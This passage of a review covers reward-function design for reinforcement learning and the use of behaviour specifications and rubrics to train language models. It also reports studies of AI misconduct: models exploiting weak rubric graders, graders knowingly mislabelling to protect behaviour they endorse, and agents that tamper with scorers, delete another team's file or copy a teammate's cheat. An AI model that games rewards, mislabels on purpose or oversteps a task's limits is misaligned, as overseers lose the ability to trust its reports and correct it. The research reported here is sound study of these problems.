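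With only the reward functions to go on, participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with both the score and a chart of the disagreements. They had the same information about the target in every condition, so the improvement came from having the rewards compared with the target for them. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

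The measured improvement is probably larger than it would be in practice. The score came from the same task metric that determined the right answer, so it nearly revealed that answer. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce. Muslimani and colleagues also tested only whether the score helps people choose between finished reward functions, and don't know whether it would help people write better ones.

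### Language models in the loop

Language models can now run the whole cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems in which a model writes several rewards, trains an agent on each, reviews the results and revises the most promising reward. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Rewards found this way typically outperform those people write by hand.

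Most of these systems choose between rewards using a benchmark score, which serves as the task metric. In Hungry Thirsty, that metric was the goal by definition. For a robot that should walk or care for a patient, the score is a proxy and subject to Goodhart's law. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots to see whether they behaved as a person would expect. Of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl like a human, 9 reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all 9 unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

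Two raters from the research team are a very small panel, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on their judgment. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these earned about as much reward as the trained agents. They point out that task descriptions usually state the goal and leave out most of how to reach it. For example, "Scratch the itch" doesn't mention force, so a person or model reading it wouldn't learn that force was limited.

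## Deriving a reward function from stated objectives

The people who trained agents in Hungry Thirsty knew the goal but had no method for turning it into reward values. Shi and Knox propose a method that starts with a task described in ordinary language. The designer reduces the task to fundamental objectives and finds measurable variables for them, then chooses a set of variables that are easy to measure and sets their weights by comparing pairs of outcomes.

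### From objectives to measurable variables

In this hypothetical example, where all numbers are invented, a designer is writing a reward function for a driverless taxi service. The designer lists objectives such as avoiding traffic, driving safely and driving smoothly, then follows Keeney's method and asks why each one matters until the answers reveal no more basic objective. Three fundamental objectives remain: minimising time, collisions and passenger discomfort.

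Each objective then needs at least one measurable proxy, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable. Time is easy to measure, and a satisfaction score can represent comfort. If nothing measurable exists, Shi and Knox suggest splitting the objective into more concrete parts. If an agent could game a single measure, they suggest using several, chosen so that doing well on all of them requires coming close to achieving the real objective.

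This stage can introduce specification errors. In their driving example, Shi and Knox use peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) to represent collisions. An emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak, so this measure would penalize the stop. The taxi company instead counts collisions directly.

### Choosing variables on a causal graph

Some variables are expensive. To measure satisfaction, the company has to survey passengers, which it can't do in a simulator. It may be cheaper to measure the things that cause satisfaction. The designer therefore draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, gives each one a cost, and looks for the cheapest set that covers every variable representing an objective. A set covers a variable if either of these is true:

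- The variable is in the set.
- The variable has at least one cause in the graph, and the set covers all of its direct causes.

| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | Cost | Represents an objective | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip time | None | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Collisions | None | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | None | 1 | No | Yes |
| Passenger satisfaction | Trip time, collisions, hard braking | 10 | Yes | No |

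Trip time and collisions have no causes in this graph, so the designer has to include them. Adding hard braking, at a cost of 1, means the set contains all three causes of satisfaction, so the designer can leave out satisfaction itself, which would cost 10. The total cost is 3 instead of 12.

The best choice is harder to see on a larger graph, but Shi and Knox prove that finding it is equivalent to a standard problem called minimum cut, which well-known algorithms solve quickly. The problem is like stopping water that flows along the arrows, from the variables with no causes to the ones that represent objectives, where blocking a variable takes as much effort as measuring it. The set of variables that stops all the water with the least effort is also the cover that takes the least effort to measure.

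### Setting the weights by comparison

Shi and Knox assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum:

R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For the taxi, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the total minutes, hard brakings and collisions for a whole trip, each made negative so that higher is better. Doubling every weight would not change how trips rank, so only the ratios between weights matter.

To find the ratios, the designer answers questions about pairs of imaginary trips. Trip A takes 20 minutes and includes one hard braking. Trip B takes 24 minutes and has none. If the designer prefers B, then B's reward must be at least as high as A's:

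−4w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0

One hard braking therefore counts for at least four minutes. Shi and Knox write the general constraint as *s*(*q* · *w*) ≥ 0, where *q* is the difference between the two trips' variables, scaled to length 1, and *s* is +1 if the designer prefers the first trip and −1 if the second. Each answer restricts the possible weights *w* to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

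Suppose the designer would also accept one hard braking to save 12 minutes. The exchange rate is then between 4 and 12 minutes, so the next question can be about 8 minutes. With more variables, finding a question that splits the remaining region well is harder, but existing optimisation methods can do it. The number of questions is O(*n* log κ), so it grows no faster than a constant times *n* log κ, where *n* is the number of reward terms, κ = *nB*/ε, *B* is the initial size of the region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With three terms, making the weights ten times more precise adds about 3 × log₂10 ≈ 10 questions, multiplied by that constant.

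Say the designer ends up with 6 minutes for a hard braking and 10,000 minutes for a collision:

R = −minutes − 6 × hard brakings − 10,000 × collisions

### What the procedure assumes

Shi and Knox prove results about the algorithms but report no experiments or user trials. They assume that an "oracle", which could be a human expert, answers the questions. How well the procedure would work in practice depends largely on four assumptions.

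The first assumption is that the designer knows the causal graph. Shi and Knox point out that trip time and collisions affect each other, but their method can't handle loops, so they keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the reverse one. In the taxi's graph, this would make trip time the only listed cause of collisions. Choosing trip time would then count as covering collisions, and the algorithm would save 1 by dropping collisions from the reward. A fuller graph would prevent this, for example by showing that following distance also causes collisions. But the designer can't tell from the definition of coverage that a cause is missing.

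The procedure also assumes that upstream variables can stand in for downstream ones. The designer first separates ends from means, but may then partly undo that step by putting means back into the reward because they are easier to measure. A tutoring system rewarded for hours of study, because study causes learning, could keep pupils at their desks without teaching them anything.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which rewarding a step toward a goal stops the agent from pursuing the goal. An ordinary state is worth 0, a stepping stone is worth −1 and the goal is worth a large number, say 100. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and needs 98 steps on average to get back to the stepping stone. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. If the designer instead gives the stepping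 stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, completing the cycle earns 1.05 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this error. If people compare short clips and prefer the one that ends in a promising position, the method treats that position as valuable in itself. Shi and Knox's questions describe whole trips, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it when a trip has consequences after it ends.

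A third assumption is that preferences are linear. Suppose a passenger would accept one hard braking to save 8 minutes, but wouldn't accept a fourth to save 20. The first answer requires w₂ ≤ 8w₁ and the second requires w₂ ≥ 20w₁, so no positive weights fit both. The designer can often fix this by adding a variable, such as the number of hard brakings after the third, but must first realise that one is needed.

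Finally, the answers have to be right. Shi and Knox see it as an advantage that their constraints never conflict, because each question splits the remaining possible region and either answer is compatible with the earlier ones. For the same reason, the procedure can't detect a mistake. If the designer gives the wrong answer about 8 minutes, every later question will be about exchange rates between 8 and 12, even if the true figure is 6. Someone who answers correctly 90% of the time, independently on each question, has only a 7% chance of getting 25 in a row right. Asking a few redundant questions would weaken the efficiency guarantee but could reveal errors.

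### Sanity checks for a finished reward

A designer can test a finished reward function regardless of how they derived it. Knox and colleagues set out eight checks in their review of reward functions for driving. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a way of driving instead of a result? |
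| 2. Preference order | Would people rank any two trips differently from the reward? |
| 3. Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving stop scoring better than staying parked? |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Does a trained agent earn reward by behaving badly? |
| 5. Missing attributes | Which wanted outcomes have no term? |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome, as a collision penalty and a repair bill might? |
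| 7. Trial and error | Did anyone change the reward to make an algorithm perform better? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends an episode? |

The second check reveals a serious flaw in the taxi's reward. A trouble-free 20-minute trip scores −20, while a taxi that never leaves its parking space scores 0. The reward favors staying parked because nobody listed getting passengers to their destination as an objective. The objectives in Shi and Knox's driving example (time, cost, collisions and discomfort) have the same gap, unless time is still counted for passengers who never arrive. More care over the graph or the weights wouldn't have fixed this, because the objective was missing from the original list.

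Suppose the designer adds 60 points for arriving. A successful trip now scores 40, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −10,010, which is the right order. Knox and colleagues could calculate the scores for a halfway crash and a parked car under nine published reward functions. Seven scored the crash higher, though one of the seven was for a racing game. This mistake is easy to make. In an example from Knox, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so the crash scores 3 and the parked car 0.

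The third check is about risk. The designer looks for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = *p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

For the taxi, 0 = 40*p* − 10,010(1 − *p*), so *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 250. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked as long as the taxi completes more than 250 trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km, that is one crash every 2,500 km, and someone who drove 15,000 km a year at that rate would crash six times a year. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10,000 to about 4 million. Few people could have reached that figure by comparing single trips, because it is hard to say how many minutes a crash is worth and easier to say what crash rate is acceptable.

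The two published rewards that passed the second check failed this one. Under the stricter of them, driving would still score better than staying parked even if the car's crash rate were 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

A realistic penalty might teach a beginner agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty fixed and phasing it in during training as a separate shaping reward.

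The checks also rely on someone thinking of the right comparison. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers can't realistically verify by hand that a driving reward never encourages bad behaviour, and calls for a framework to validate rewards automatically. Existing methods of generating critical driving scenarios could be a first step.

### Comparing whole rankings

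The agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues tested in Hungry Thirsty extends the second check to a whole list of outcomes. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where a trajectory is a record of what an agent did in one run. The full formula allows for ties:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

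The list can include gambles. Suppose the designer ranks a successful taxi trip first, staying parked second, a trip with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash third and a certain crash last. Under the revised reward, the gamble has an expected score of about 30, so it ranks above staying parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

The same disagreement would be easy to overlook in a longer list. With 12 outcomes, one reversed pair lowers the coefficient only to 0.97, even if that pair is the one about crashes. A designer should look at which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient. The choice of outcomes also matters, because the coefficient can't reveal a problem in situations the list leaves out. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied runs closely matched scores from 1,200, but a taxi can get into far more situations than an agent on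 a small grid.

In the user study, the coefficient helped participants choose better rewards and lowered their average mental workload rating from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Without it, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, although three of the 11 chose correctly every time.

Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. This time the target came from one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants saw 15 of these pairs and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

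Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it (*p* = 0.042). The group without it had five people, and its published average and standard error imply that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. One more success in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

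The researchers also had a computer fit the weights directly to the 148 choices, using a method designed to tolerate some wrong answers. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of the people who had the coefficient. Agents trained with the environment's standard reward did so 100% of the time, so a person's comparisons were useful but left out something important.

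### Turning a written description into weights

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, come closest to testing Shi and Knox's procedure. In their system, two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss what people might want from a task and write a small set of measurable features. The system then generates pairs of outcomes described by those features, collects preferences between them and fits a weighted sum of the features to those preferences. It doesn't use a causal graph, and no human users took part.

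They tried it on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic that Pan and colleagues had used. Each simulation had two hidden "true" rewards for the system to recover. In one set of tests, a language model with a written description of the objectives supplied the preferences. For comparison, the researchers also asked a model to write the reward in one go from the same description. The table shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the result and the true reward in two of the six cases.

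| Method | Insulin, minimising health risks | Traffic, maximising average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Write the reward with no description | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Write the reward from a realistic description | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Write the reward from an extremely detailed description | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Compare outcomes using the realistic description | 0.85 | 0.95 |

When the only objective was to maximise average speed, a description was enough for the model to write a good reward. In the insulin task, even an extremely detailed description barely helped it do so, but a realistic description was enough for it to judge pairs of outcomes well. A written target may be more useful for judging particular cases than for choosing weights directly, perhaps because a reader can apply a description to two concrete outcomes without working out every trade-off in advance.

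With the realistic description, comparison did worse than direct writing on the other traffic objective, which balanced speed against safe distances. Each method had only three runs per case, and the insulin results for direct writing varied widely. The descriptions also came from models that had seen the true reward or a summary of it, so they may be better than what a person would write. In a separate test with preferences taken from the true reward, the system used 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons, far more than most people would answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly compare imaginary outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

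### Automated reward design

Other systems hold the written instruction fixed and search for a reward that produces the described behaviour. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a formal problem. Given an instruction *I*, an environment *E*, a training method *L* and a score *S* for how well behaviour follows the instruction, find a reward

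R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

A designer can train an agent on each candidate reward function, score the agent's behaviour against the written instruction, and keep the reward function whose agent scores highest. Because the instruction is the target, the search can change the reward function freely without changing what counts as success.

The RDA system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write four or eight candidate reward functions. RDA trains an agent on each one, then gives GPT-5 images of what the agent did. GPT-5 marks every subtask as a success, partial success or failure, and explains what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the best reward function, and RDA repeats the cycle for five rounds.

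In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, maintain contact with it and push it to a target. By the second round the package reached the target every time, but the robot was leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact, rewrote the subtask to require both hands and changed the reward to give no credit for moving the package unless the robot used both. The score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical results, without observations of the behaviour, scored 0.28.

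The table gives averages for 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm and four tasks with a humanoid.

| Source of the reward | Arm: followed instruction | Arm: succeeded | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The humanoid tasks came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. The designers of the original rewards had never seen these instructions, so their score of 0.25 is a little unfair, though their rewards also rarely achieved the basic goal. In a test on two tasks, most of the improvement came from looking at the behaviour, which raised the score for following the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82.

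The formal problem takes *S* as given, but in practice *S* is another proxy. GPT-5's marks determine which reward is kept each round, and a different model, GPT-4.1, scores videos of the final agents on how well they follow the instruction. Neither model has access to everything that matters. Images wouldn't show, for instance, that the robot in the itch-scratching task was pressing hard enough to cause severe pain.

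GPT-5's marks aren't fully independent of the reward either. Its prompt includes the reward function and the values the agent earned, with an instruction to use them as evidence. If a reward mistakenly counted a forearm as a hand, the agent would earn points for hand contact, and those points would support a mark of success. Goodhart's law suggests that picking the best of many candidates makes such errors more likely to survive. Using a second model for the final scores helps, but two models from the same company may miss the same errors. The success rates are safer in this respect because the simulator's own code computes them, but they would count a thrown package as delivered.

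*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a language model to derive both the rewards and the performance measures from a description of the task. This saves people from having to define success themselves, but if the model misreads the description, the reward and the measure can both be wrong in the same way. The average candidate reward function in that study failed, so the method also depends heavily on the measure to identify the good ones.

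A designer could test the judge before starting the search. People would rank a dozen varied videos according to the written instruction, the judge would rank the same videos, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would measure how closely the two rankings agree. Some of the videos should show the goal being achieved in an unacceptable way, such as by throwing a package, because an unreliable judge does the most damage in those cases.

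## Written behaviour specifications and rubrics in language-model training

Some companies describe how their chatbot should behave in a long document called a behaviour specification. A robot designer can often describe a task in a sentence, but a chatbot has to help millions of people who want different things. These specifications are some of the most ambitious written targets in AI, but developers use them only indirectly when training a model.

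### From document to trained model

OpenAI's behaviour specification is called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also contains a chain of command for deciding whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree.

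In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its model Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

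A training algorithm needs numbers, so the developer has to convert the document into a reward. In outline, there are five stages:

1. The developer writes the document.
2. People or language models turn it into example conversations, or into criteria for judging answers.
3. A grader, usually another language model, compares the trained model's answers with the criteria.
4. A program combines the grader's judgements into a reward.
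5. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Developers can also train a model directly on the example conversations, without a grader. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution both to create training data and to rank responses.

Each stage can lose part of what the developer meant. In this invented example, the developer wants the model to give useful, honest feedback on people's writing.

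| Stage | What it contains | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Document | "Give honest feedback, with care for the writer" | How blunt to be with a nervous beginner |
| Criterion | "The answer names at least one weakness" | Whether the weakness matters |
| Grader | Accepts "it could be even longer" as a weakness | Whether the criticism is sincere |
| Reward | 0.8 | Which criterion the answer failed |
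| Trained model | Adds a trivial criticism to every answer | The reason for criticising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Graders can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the criteria. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes case studies in which Claude-based graders knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed.

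OpenAI has measured the combined result by testing its models against the Spec. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Such a score measures how far the model is from the document, but not which stage caused the gap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new training methods.

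OpenAI and Anthropic now rely more on broad values and explanations than on detailed rules. OpenAI removed much of its guidance on style, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes Anthropic's view that models need to understand the reasons behind what people ask them to do. This approach may help a model in situations nobody anticipated, but it also leaves more decisions to the people or models that turn the values into examples and criteria.

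### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each question in training and calculated the reward as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here *k* is the number of criteria, and cⱼ is 1 if the grader marks criterion *j* as met and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

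One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq, shows the calculation, discusses the patient's test results and warns about the risks. Answer B is a single sentence that recommends about 150 mEq as a partial correction, to avoid the dangers of correcting too fast.

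| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidity is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
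| Doesn't recommend the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9 ÷ 5.3 = 0.55 | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 |

Answer A gets the higher reward even though it recommends five times the right dose. If the grader also overlooks that A omits the reduced dose required by the fourth criterion, A's reward rises to 0.68. The designer could fix the ranking by giving the correct dose a weight above 1.3, or above 2.0 to allow for that grading mistake. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is hard in a dataset the size of Gunjal and colleagues' medical one, with about 20,000 questions.

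In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, so a dangerous dose can outweigh everything else. This version performed best overall, but the weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer got its reward.

### Gains from rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They compared grading with rubrics to asking the grader for a mark from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

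A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark with no criteria | 23.9% |
| Mark based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
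| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The improvement from 23.9% to 32.0% is some of the most direct evidence that writing criteria before grading helps. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the criteria explicit, although o3-mini, which wrote the rubrics, was more capable than the grader and might have added information the grader lacked. When the grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the rubrics itself in a similar experiment, the trained model still scored 32.7%.

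However, two features of HealthBench favour training with rubrics. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes could have kept that advantage in the test. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which avoid both problems.

When Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed list of criteria for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the model did worse than with rubrics written for each question. They suggest that the general list missed what particular questions required. A company that starts from broad values may have the same problem unless it works out what those values mean in specific cases.

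The details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. The score with the full rubrics was 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the models writing the rubrics were bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks of a model's answers. A maths reward based only on the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess, while a rubric can penalise the faulty reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which a mixture of the two rewards did better than either alone.

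### Meeting the criteria without doing the task well

A model can get a high rubric score because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

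To detect exploitation of the grader, researchers looked at criteria that the grader had newly marked the trained model as meeting. They calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

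With the weak grader, the model's reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Its HealthBench performance peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gains. With the strong grader, the model improved until training ended.

About a third of the mistakes involved criteria with several parts. For example, if a rubric requires an answer to name both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs, an answer that mentions only fever should get no credit, but the grader often gave full credit in cases like this. It also credited claims that an answer had only implied, or accepted the right general topic in place of the specific point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting criteria into single claims might prevent some of these mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

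A better grader doesn't fix omissions in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

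A plausible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. As training continued, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs more easily than every way an answer could mislead readers or waste their time. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more balanced rubrics to test this explanation.

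The panel consisted of language models, so its preferences aren't a perfect measure of quality either. It agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that its overall preferences are equally reliable. The reversal is still hard to dismiss, because the same three models preferred different answers depending on whether they had the rubric.

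Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require the panel. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric, and it tracked the panel's rubric scores in every run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. However, it can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

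Other researchers are trying to stop models from exploiting rubrics. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't keep optimising the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and some teams update rubrics during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues study how exploitation begins by giving a grader known biases and watching for when the model starts to use them.

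### Stress tests of behaviour specifications

Researchers can also look for faults in the specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes the largest such test. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must prioritize one legitimate value over another. For instance, a user might ask for encouragement before putting their savings into a poor business plan, which sets kindness against honesty. The researchers gave the scenarios to 12 leading models and measured how much the responses differed.

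If a specification clearly settles a case, models that follow it should respond similarly. If it doesn't, each model must rely on whatever else it learned in training. Comparing models' responses is therefore an easy way to find passages that may need work. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, and violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where disagreement was high.

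The researchers examined these cases and found three kinds of fault. Some principles contradicted each other, some passages were too general to show which of two acceptable responses was better, and others were open to more than one reasonable interpretation. The researchers also found that models from different developers consistently favoured different values.

The link between disagreement and violations doesn't prove that the specification caused them. Hard cases could produce both even if the specification were perfect, and models from different companies may disagree because they were trained differently. Agreement doesn't prove that the specification is clear, since all the models could make the same mistake. A reviewer still has to read the relevant passages, but can use the disagreements to decide where to start.

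As in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, a written target let the researchers identify errors. The tests predate OpenAI's October 2026 revision, so some of the faults may be gone. But if Mowshowitz is right about the new examples, the difficult cases still need the most attention.

### Current rates of cheating on agent tasks

Evaluators can also measure whether models do what people asked or only appear to. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

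The table shows the percentage of runs in which some of the 20 tested models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
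| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from the two companies with the best-known behaviour specifications took the top seven places, but this doesn't establish that the specifications reduced cheating. Rates vary widely within a single company. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and the range among Google's models is even wider. The companies also differ in their training tasks, graders, monitoring and model capabilities, any of which could affect cheating. The estimates are imprecise too, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

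A model's behaviour can also change greatly with its circumstances, even when its training stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

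To find out whether a better document reduces cheating, a developer would have to train copies of one model on different documents, keep everything else the same and run a test like Gray Swan's. The published rates are useful for choosing a model, but they can't replace that experiment.

### Written rules and learned preferences

Developers can also train a model without writing down what makes an answer good. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward.

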